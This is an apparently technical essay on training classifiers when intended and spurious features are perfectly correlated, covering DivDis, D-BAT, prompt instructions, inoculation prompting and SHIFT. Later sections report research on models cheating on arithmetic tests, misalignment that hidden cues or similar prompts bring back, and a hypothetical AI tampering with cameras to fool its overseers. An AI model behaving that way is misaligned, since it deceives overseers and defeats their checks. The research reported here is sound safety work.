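"Agree to Disagree" proves that D-BAT separates two features that match the label perfectly, if the first network uses only one of them and the unlabelled data consist of conflict examples. The second network must fit the labels while giving the opposite answer to the first on every unlabelled input, so it follows the other feature. This can fail if the first network uses both features. If ERM had learned "both required" for the code classifier, the second network would have had to give the opposite answers on English code and Spanish prose. It would then have learned "either sufficient", and neither network would have learned the code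 rule.

Damien Teney and colleagues had earlier proposed training a set of models on the same labels and penalising any two whose input gradients point in similar directions. A model's input gradient measures how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that this method compares the gradients at the training points, so it can push the models towards different rules without target data.

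For a linear classifier with a score of $\alpha c+\beta l$, the gradient with respect to the code and language features is $(\alpha,\beta)$. The code rule has the gradient $(1,0)$ and the language rule $(0,1)$, which are at right angles. Whenever two such classifiers have gradients at right angles and both fit the developer's labels, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is positive for each, one has $\alpha>\beta$ and classifies conflict examples by code, while the other has $\beta>\alpha$ and classifies them by language. With thousands of input dimensions, however, two gradients can be at right angles without involving different meaningful features.

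Pagliardini and colleagues also point out that because the method applies its penalty to features from a fixed, pretrained encoder, it can't recover a feature the encoder has discarded.

### Results when the correlation is complete

Lee and colleagues tested two-model versions of these ideas on Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds without minority groups. An ordinary ensemble consists of networks that start from different random weights.

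| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0 |
| Gradient diversity, as reimplemented by Lee and colleagues | 33.4 |
| DivDis without the term against constant answers | 77.5 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble hardly helped, because random starting weights don't make the networks different enough. In a separate three-dimensional example, independently trained networks all used a similar mixture of the three features, while the DivDis heads specialised.

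DivDis also reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC and 85.6% on the CelebA task where the label is an open mouth and the spurious feature is lipstick. The standard methods scored at most 40.5% and 59.3% on these tasks. But when the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1%, below ERM (71.9%) and Group DRO (83.7%).

DivDis outperformed two methods that used 128 labels from the target data, though it used only four. One of these methods added the labelled images to the training set, and the other, DFR, retrained only the last layer. Neither had access to the unlabelled target images that DivDis used, so the comparison shows that few labels are needed to choose between rules that have already been learned, not that four labelled images contain more information than 128.

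Improvements on real medical data were smaller. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on chest X-rays, using unlabelled images, half of which showed a chest drain. The AUC for detecting collapsed lungs rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis in patients without a drain, and barely changed in patients with one.

D-BAT improved test accuracy on artificial tasks. It raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on digits whose colour matched the label throughout training, from 52.9% to 94.8% on images that joined digits to clothing, and from 50.0% to 73.3% on images that joined digits to vehicles. The last result is close to DivDis's accuracy of just over 75% on the same kind of data.

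In these tests, the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried unlabelled images from other classes, such as digits joined to frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. Accuracy was still 89.0% for clothing but only 58.0% for vehicles. A developer without target data can try other inputs that combine the features in new ways, but they may not work as well.

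Unlabelled data from another source can also give the second network a shortcut. If all the developer's unlabelled passages came from a website with an unusual layout, the second network could classify by language on passages that look like her training data and reverse its answers on passages with that layout. It would fit every label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled passage without learning anything about code. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than using a new feature.

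### More than two matching features

Teney and colleagues designed a harder test in which each image is a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four match the label in training. The score for each feature is the highest accuracy that any model in the set reaches on images labelled by that feature alone. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with the gradient method at two image sizes. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the last row gives an upper bound for the smaller images.

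| Method and image size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient diversity, 8 models, 16×16 pixels | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient diversity, 16 models, 16×16 pixels | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| DivDis, 2 heads, 16×16 pixels | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 16×16 pixels | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient diversity, 16 models, 32×32 pixels | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
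| DivDis, 4 heads, 32×32 pixels | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |
| Upper bound, 16×16 pixels | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

On the small images, the gradient method did better than DivDis on the object, and its eight-model version also did better on the house number. Its results improved further with up to 96 models. But it used far more parameters (54,304 for 16 models, against 3,496 for DivDis with four heads) and failed when its models shared their earlier layers. On the larger images, it found only the digit. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of input dimensions, which affects comparisons of input gradients but not of predictions.

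DivDis hardly found the object at either size. If the object had been the intended feature, using more labels to choose between heads could not have fixed this, because the chosen rule has to be one that some head has already learned.

### The best rate of conflict in the unlabelled data

The rules that models learn with DivDis and D-BAT depend partly on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues studied the effect of the conflict rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples on which the intended and spurious rules disagree. Their Proposition 1 uses a square divided into four quadrants. The intended rule labels a point positive if it lies in the right half, and the spurious rule does so if it lies in the lower half. The training points fill the upper-left quadrant, where both rules answer negative, and the lower-right quadrant, where both answer positive.

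We assume that the first model has learned the spurious rule and that the second must separate the classes with a straight line through the centre. Comparing the methods at two conflict rates shows how they differ.

**Every unlabelled point is a conflict example.** D-BAT requires the second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled point. Many lines do this, from the vertical line of the intended rule to the horizontal line that reverses the spurious rule. Of these, only the intended rule classifies every training point correctly, so D-BAT finds it. DivDis trains the second model to be independent of the first, so the two should agree on half the unlabelled points. The diagonal line that cuts both conflict quadrants in half achieves this, but it misclassifies half of the conflict examples.

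When half the unlabelled points are conflict examples, the intended rule agrees with the spurious one on exactly half the points, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT requires the models to disagree on every unlabelled point, including those that resemble the training set. Its penalty becomes infinite if two completely confident models agree on a point, so in theory the second model learns the reverse of the spurious rule and gets every training label wrong.

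Between these two rates, a short calculation gives DivDis's error. The second model has to disagree with the first on half of all unlabelled points, and it can do so only on conflict examples if it is to fit the training labels. If these make up a share $q$ of the points, it classifies $\frac{1}{2q}$ of them correctly and gets the remaining

$$1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

wrong. This is one half at $q=1$, one third at $q=0.75$ and zero at $q=0.5$. Benoit and colleagues prove the result for a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence. In their experiments, standard DivDis also recovered the intended rule at a conflict rate of 50% and missed it at 100%.

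On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT likewise did best at a conflict rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Adjusting the weight $\alpha$ or adding more models didn't make up for the drop. The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

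| Conflict rate in the unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 50% | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0% | 74.6 | 73.2 |

D-BAT's 94.8% on digits and clothing also came from unlabelled data with a 50% conflict rate, so an unfavourable rate doesn't always lead to a poor result.

Many developers will have target data with few conflict examples. At a conflict rate of 5%, the code and language rules agree on 95% of passages and have a mutual information of 0.49 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. DivDis can then reduce its penalty further only by making the heads disagree about Spanish code or English prose, so at least one head gets some passages like the labelled ones wrong. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable conflict rate, or combining the two penalties in proportions based on an estimate of the rate. At a conflict rate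 of zero, neither method can separate the two rules, because they agree on every target passage.

### Why the result depends on the network

Requiring rules to fit the labels and disagree on the target data still leaves many possible rules. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ target examples with yes-or-no labels, there can be $2n-1$ rules where any two agree on at most half the examples and none is more than 50% accurate.

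For example, with four target passages, one possible rule gets all four wrong and six get exactly two right. Any two of these seven rules agree on two passages or none, so they are as diverse as the methods require, but the best of them is no better than guessing. A flexible network could represent any of these rules and still fit every training label. DivDis and D-BAT therefore depend on the network's inductive bias to find a useful rule.

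Benoit and colleagues tested this dependence by running both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. For DivDis, they kept the better of the two heads. These are some of the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds-CC, in per cent.

| Network | ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
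| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

Switching from the best network to the second best lowered DivDis's score by about 21 points and D-BAT's by about 10. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in several visual styles, both methods did best with the vision transformer in the last row, but DivDis still reached only 70.7%, less than ERM's 75.9%. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, didn't reliably predict how well it would work with either method.

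DivDis scored 70.5% in tests by Benoit and colleagues, below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and turned off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies in training. DivDis still beat ERM by 40 points with the same network.

The best choice of network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues chose training images on which the true label matched two spurious rules, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. When the first spurious rule was wrong on every unlabelled image and the second on half of them, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they swapped the two rates, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT's second model does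 well only if the unlabelled data contradict what its first model learned.

Training more models didn't make up for a poor choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with the second-best network scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and a version with 64 heads did worse than one with two. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain beyond two models in any of their tests. Four heads did find more features than two on the collages, but the collages have four features that match the label, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones. Extra heads may be worth trying when the developer suspects several spurious features, though not as a substitute for trying another network.

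### When nobody can label a conflict example

An agent in a game faces the same choice between rules, except that its candidates are goals. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues apply the idea to the game in which the coin is always at the right end of the training levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right end, and record which situations earn a reward.
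2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, and save images from the first 50 time steps of each without any reward information.
3. Compare these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and construct two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the coin and the other reaching the right end.
4. Show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which is correct.
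5. Train the agent on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen reward function in place of real rewards.

The person's answer is one bit of information. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that never receives it and maximises the average of the two candidate rewards. The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
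|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, without human feedback | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, with one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent runs into the coin by accident. The ordinary agent did less than four percentage points better, and after passing the coin it kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The ACE agent went back for the coin when it had passed it, but still failed to get it in 28% of levels. ACE is a proprietary algorithm and the results come from its developers, so they are weaker evidence than results from a published method.

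The prudent agent did better than the ordinary one because an agent can achieve both goals by collecting the coin and then going to the right end. A classifier can't satisfy two rules when they require different answers, but the developer can accept the answer wherever the code head and the language head agree. If only 5% of her inputs are conflict examples, she can do this for the other 95%.

For the rest, the classifier can abstain and pass the input to a person. Averaging the models' probabilities is a simple way to detect these cases, because two confident models that disagree have an average close to 50%. Pagliardini and colleagues tested how well D-BAT ensembles recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to classify five classes of images and to disagree on five others, then showed them images from a different collection. D-BAT usually gave its chosen class a probability below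 0.7, while ordinary ensembles often gave theirs more than 0.9. D-BAT's average accuracy on the original classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

Abstaining when the heads disagree can work even if neither has learned the intended rule. Heads that learned "both required" and "either sufficient" also disagree on every conflict example, so a person would review the same passages as if the heads had learned the code and language rules. Abstaining can fail when both heads follow spurious features. If one uses language and the other uses line length, both will label a Spanish poem with short lines as code, and nobody will check it.

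Whether to abstain also depends on how bad an error is compared with asking a person. If the developer considers the two rules equally likely to be right, a guess on a conflict example will be wrong half the time on average, so asking is worthwhile only if it is less than half as bad as an error. When no person is available, the classifier can still have reason to prefer one answer if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose one head recognises collapsed lungs and the other recognises chest drains, nobody knows which is which, and they disagree about an X-ray. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and missing a collapsed lung has a loss of 10, calling the patient healthy has an average loss of 5 and calling the patient sick has an average loss of 0.5, so the classifier should raise the alarm. The prudent agent weighs outcomes in the same way when it maximises the average of two rewards.

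If a person can answer even one question, the developer can use the models' disagreement to choose it. The developer can show someone a passage of English code and a passage of Spanish prose, each labeled "code" by a different head, and ask which label is correct.

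## Telling the model which feature is meant

If the developer has no passages of English code to label, she can still state what her labels record, for example whether a passage is code. Her passages and labels don't contain that information, since the developer who wants to tell Spanish from English has the same two piles. The two developers' statements differ, so a procedure that uses the statement along with the data can give each of them the right classifier.

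The statement has no effect on training until something connects it to particular inputs. The developer can make that connection by marking parts of each input herself, or she can use a model that has already learned what "code" means from other data. That data usually included the combinations of features missing from her training set. A large language model's training text, for instance, contains plenty of English code and Spanish prose.

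### Marking what should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an annotator mark the parts of an input that should not affect the answer. Training then penalises the model if small changes to those parts would change its output. The loss is

$$\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

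The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked component $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term is the ordinary penalty on large weights.

Suppose a classifier receives code and language as two separate inputs, $c$ and $l$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and scores a passage by $\alpha c+\beta l$. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, Spanish code scores $+4$ and English prose $-4$. With $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=0$ the scores are the same, so both classifiers have the same cross-entropy on every training passage. The weight penalty is lower for the first, whose squared weights sum to 8, than for the second, whose squared weights sum to 16. If the developer marks $l$ as irrelevant, the second term adds $\beta^2(1-2p)^2$ per passage,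 where $p$ is the probability of "code". This is 3.7 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, so a large enough $\lambda_1$ gives the second classifier the lower total loss.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of 5 by 5 pixels in which two features were completely correlated. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. The other class had neither property. Networks trained from different random starting weights consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This required marks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, but 50 marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties or fewer marks, the network often learned a mixture of both rules.

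They also added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty and 96% with the squares marked and the penalty applied. The same network also reached 96% on ordinary digits.

The developer can't choose $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy, because her validation set has the same correlation as her training set. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the model did no better than guessing.

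If nobody can say which parts of the input are irrelevant, a first model's gradients can be used to mark the parts that a second model should avoid. Ross and colleagues penalised a second network for relying on the parts of the image where the first network's gradients were largest, and it learned the top-row rule. A third network, penalised for using either rule, did no better than chance, which suggests that the images contained no further rule to find, but a person still has to choose between the first two networks.

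### Drawing the mask from a description

Marking thousands of photographs by hand is slow. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, generate the marks from a short phrase, using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web:

1. Write phrases that describe the subject of the task, such as "a photo of a bird".
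2. Use CLIP and Grad-CAM to compute a map for each training image $i$, with a value $a_{ip}$ near 1 where pixel $p$ matches the phrase and near 0 elsewhere.
3. Train an ordinary image classifier with an added penalty on its gradients outside the highlighted area:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac1m\sum_i\sum_p(1-a_{ip})\,|g_{ip}|,$$

where $m$ is the number of images in a batch and $g_{ip}$ is the gradient of the classifier's output for image $i$ with respect to pixel $p$.

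The phrase doesn't have to distinguish the classes. "A bird" describes both landbirds and waterbirds, and the classifier learns the difference from the labels. Petryk and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Average over the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
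| Ordinary training | 69.8 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 70.5 | 34.8 |
| Attention learned without a description | 72.2 | 41.6 |
| CLIP without further training | 73.2 | 43.5 |
| Logistic regression on CLIP's features | 68.4 | 32.2 |
| Attention guided by the description | 79.7 | 56.7 |

The description raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points over ordinary training, to 56.7%. That is only a little better than guessing between two classes, and well below the 76.5% that the same method reached when 5% of training images were conflict examples. CLIP's own features were not enough, since a classifier trained on them with the correlated labels did worse than CLIP did with no further training.

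Petryk and colleagues then kept the training images and labels but changed the phrases to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and tested how well the classifier recognised the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training. Accuracy therefore improved on whichever of the two tasks the phrases described, as expected if the phrases supply the missing information.

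These results depended partly on conflict examples, because the researchers chose their main settings using a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. A developer without such images would need another rule for choosing settings, such as the one Ross and colleagues recommend.

### When both features are in the same place

Both methods penalise a model for using certain places in the input, so they work only if the intended and spurious features are in different places, as a bird and its background are. The developer could mark the comments in her Spanish code as irrelevant and leave the program itself unmarked. But in her English prose, the same words make the passage both English and prose, so she can't mark one feature without marking the other.

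Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the spurious feature, since both show in the face. Similarly, in a chest X-ray, a drain lies in the space around the collapsed lung, so a mask that covers the drain may also hide signs of the disease.

The map can also be wrong. CLIP had difficulty locating meat on cluttered plates, and the classifier then failed to ignore the rest of the plate. Petryk and colleagues expect similar trouble with complicated descriptions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table".

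Even a perfect mask can rule out only features outside the relevant area. These can include features nobody has thought of, but the mask can't stop a bird classifier from using feather colour.

### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

A language model can take the description in its prompt, so the features don't have to be in different places. The feature-strength experiments tested this by adding an instruction to each training example. One instruction told the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it used, "ignoring every other property of the text". The researchers named each feature of the 663 pairs in turn, which made 1,326 conditions, and compared each condition with a neutral prompt of the same form.

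Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of conditions. This included most of the conditions where the classifier had favoured the other feature, which are the ones that matter to the developer. But the shift may be too small to change which feature the classifier uses. If a classifier favours language over code by 5 nats and the instruction moves it 3 nats towards code, it still classifies conflict examples by language.

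Classifiers followed some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, less when the researchers named them. A classifier that already follows leetspeak almost completely has little room to follow it more. The instruction worked better in a larger model with 27 billion parameters, where it was effective even for lying and the other weak safety-related features.

Gradient starvation is one possible explanation, though the experiments didn't test it. If the model can already classify by code when instructed to, it gets the training labels right from the start. Its errors are then small, and so are the corrections that would otherwise teach it to use language. An instruction to look for lies doesn't give the same early advantage to a small model that can't yet recognise them.

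The developer can check whether an instruction had any effect by training one classifier with an instruction to use code and another with an instruction to use language, then testing both on a few conflict examples. If both classify by language, the instruction had no effect. Testing only the second classifier wouldn't reveal this, because it would have used language anyway. Using the requested feature is evidence that the instruction worked only if the model doesn't already favour that feature. She may need to write or generate the test passages, but she doesn't need labels to compare the classifiers.

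### Why probes hardly respond

The same instructions had little effect on probes. The researchers placed the instruction before the passage, so it could influence the model's activations for every word that followed. It changed the model's answers but hardly changed those activations.

In the earlier calculation, a linear probe followed language because language had a longer activation vector than code, with a squared length of 10 against 4. If the instruction adds the same vector to every passage's activations, that vector cancels in the difference between the two classes. To change the result, the instruction would have to lengthen the code vector or shorten the language vector by a factor of more than $\sqrt{10/4}\approx1.58$.

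Someone building a lie detector therefore can't correct a probe's training data by adding an instruction to look for lies. Fine-tuning a model with the instruction is more promising, especially if the model is large. The disadvantage is that a separate fine-tuned detector has to process the text again, while a probe reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway.

The result applies to probes that average activations over the whole passage. A probe on the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, might respond better. Differences in activations at that token predicted the feature strengths of fine-tuned models better than differences in the averages did (rank correlation 0.85 versus 0.63). A developer who needs a probe for other reasons should still try to get conflict examples.

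### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer names the unwanted feature instead. She adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when she uses the model. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction and not behave that way by default.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capitals. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits and carried them over to other topics. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and used almost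 no capitals. Inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, but it did not have this effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The same approach reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three training sets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks.

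Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a case closer to the developer's problem. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using reviews that all scored 3 or 4 if they mentioned ambiance and 0, 1 or 2 if they didn't. They reversed this correlation in the test data. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Prompts that stated the correlation as a fact, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", did better than prompts that told the model to give those reviews higher scores. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

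In another of their training sets, the user's solution to each maths problem was always right, so agreeing with the user always meant giving the correct answer. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong solutions, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt far less effective.

### How inoculation works

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test whether the prompt's meaning matters, they first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A second invented association, between the name Alice and capital letters, had a weaker effect.

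Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea in a formula. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the untrained model shows a trait under a neutral prompt, $T_s$ how strongly it does so under the inoculation prompt, and $T^*$ the level in the training answers. After training with the inoculation prompt, the trait under a neutral prompt changes by about

$$k\,(T^*-T_s),$$

where $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose $k=1$, $T_0=5$ and $T^*=95$ on a scale of 100. Ordinary training raises the trait by 90 points. If the inoculation prompt already produces a level of 80 before training, the increase is only 15. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1 for most traits.

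The formula suggests choosing the prompt that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour and how well it worked was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. The rule failed for a model that had not learned to follow instructions, because none of the prompts produced the behaviour.

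The prompt must also not stop the model from learning the wanted trait. When the training answers were both playful and brief, Wichers and colleagues could inoculate against brevity and keep the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

This could be a serious problem for the code classifier. If the developer's training prompt states that Spanish passages belong to one class and English passages to the other, a capable model gets every label right by using language, which leaves little error from which it could learn about code. By the same reasoning, the earlier experiments worked because the unwanted feature didn't fully account for the training outputs. An instruction to speak Spanish doesn't produce capitals, and a mention of ambiance doesn't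 determine whether a score is 3 or 4. When there are only two classes and the correlation is complete, naming the intended feature seems better.

### When the unwanted behaviour returns

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in the model, where the right prompt can trigger it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models, which could cheat on arithmetic tasks by exploiting the test, did so nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. Tan and colleagues had already found that system prompts about writing code could bring back broad misalignment in models they had inoculated.

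Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined this more systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They inoculated models against misalignment from three datasets, and the models behaved well on standard tests. But the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself generally reduced the problem, as did including written reasoning, but neither removed it.

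Models can learn such cues without an inoculation prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a message about being bored on a fishing trip, and never to the same message about a road trip.

Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't avoid this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model a new token for the purpose and reports that English synonyms of the token, or prompts that negate it, often still produced the unwanted behaviour. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

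Wichers and colleagues report further limits. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more likely to follow explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection can weaken with longer training. The developer must also know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it.

A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with no instruction and with the original instruction, paraphrases of it, its negation and harmless prompts in the same style. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose these prompts. The prompts whose activations were closest to those under the inoculation prompt brought the behaviour back most strongly, and similarity of activations predicted this effect better than similarity of text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer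 Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which is to restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to give the answers it gives when the prompt is absent.

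## Inspecting and editing what the model computes

An inoculated model can behave well under every prompt the developer tries and still misbehave under one she hasn't thought of. She can look inside the model instead of searching for that prompt. She can also look inside her code classifier. The code rule and the language rule give identical outputs on all her passages, but two networks that follow different rules may differ in their intermediate computations.

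In the simplest form of the problem, two classifiers agree on every available input, but only one gives its answers for the intended reason. The developer may examine the activations of both, but has no labelled conflict examples, and must identify which one it is.

The problem has a strict and a relaxed version. In the strict version, the person training the model has only task inputs on which the classifiers agree, though she may also use unrelated unlabelled text, such as the underlying language model's training text. The relaxed version adds unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. DivDis and D-BAT need such inputs.

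Two cases motivate the problem. In the first, a developer trains a classifier to recognise true statements, using statements that experts can check. "True" and "believed by experts" give the same labels for all of these statements. The labels would differ only for statements the experts are wrong about, which the experts can't label correctly. In the second, an AI system is supposed to bring about some outcome, and people judge its success by measurements such as camera images. A classifier trained on cases without tampering could learn to recognise either the outcome itself or measurements that show it, and these differ once the system tampers with the cameras.

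### Splitting activations into internal features

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Each direction $v_i$ is an internal feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training reduces this error while penalising activity, so that most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given input. No one specifies the features in advance. To interpret a feature, a person reads the passages that activate it most and checks which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

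### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to correct a classifier trained on a complete correlation. Their method is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on short professional biographies, with profession as the intended feature and gender as the spurious one. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The steps were as follows:

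1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to separate the professors from the nurses.
2. Estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
3. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, for example because they promoted language associated with women.
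4. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their activity to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies with those features still switched off.

The effect of a feature in step 2 is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is switched off. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. A single gradient can underestimate the effect when the classifier is already confident. Suppose a passage of Spanish code has log-odds of 5 for "code", with 4 from a feature for Spanish and 1 from a feature for function definitions. Switching off the Spanish feature raises the loss by 0.307, but the estimate from the gradient at full activity is only 0.027. Marks and colleagues averaged ten gradients taken at activity levels between zero and the actual value, which gives a better estimate.

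They tested the classifiers on biographies in which all four combinations of gender and profession were equally common. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
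| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 internal features switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data and came within three points of it in the worst group. The first two columns show that the improvement came from female professors and male nurses. The original classifier was right about only 24.5% of them. Switching off the 55 features raised this to 84.5%, and retraining raised it to 91.1%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99.3% to 92.5% when the features were switched off, then rose to 95.1% with retraining. The retraining data still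 contained the complete correlation, but most of the information about gender was no longer available to the classifier.

A simpler method, the concept bottleneck, classifies a biography by how similar its representation is to those of various concepts. It did well, but not as well as SHIFT. Applying SHIFT to single neurons failed because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used labels from the balanced data to choose which neurons to switch off, the result was much worse than with internal features.

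SHIFT can reveal a spurious attribute that the developer hadn't considered, so nobody had to suspect gender beforehand. A developer who already knows the attribute can remove it statistically if she has suitable data. With SHIFT, she still has to state which features are relevant to the task. A developer who wanted to classify the same people by gender would have kept many of the 55 features that the researchers removed.

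### Can a person tell what a feature represents?

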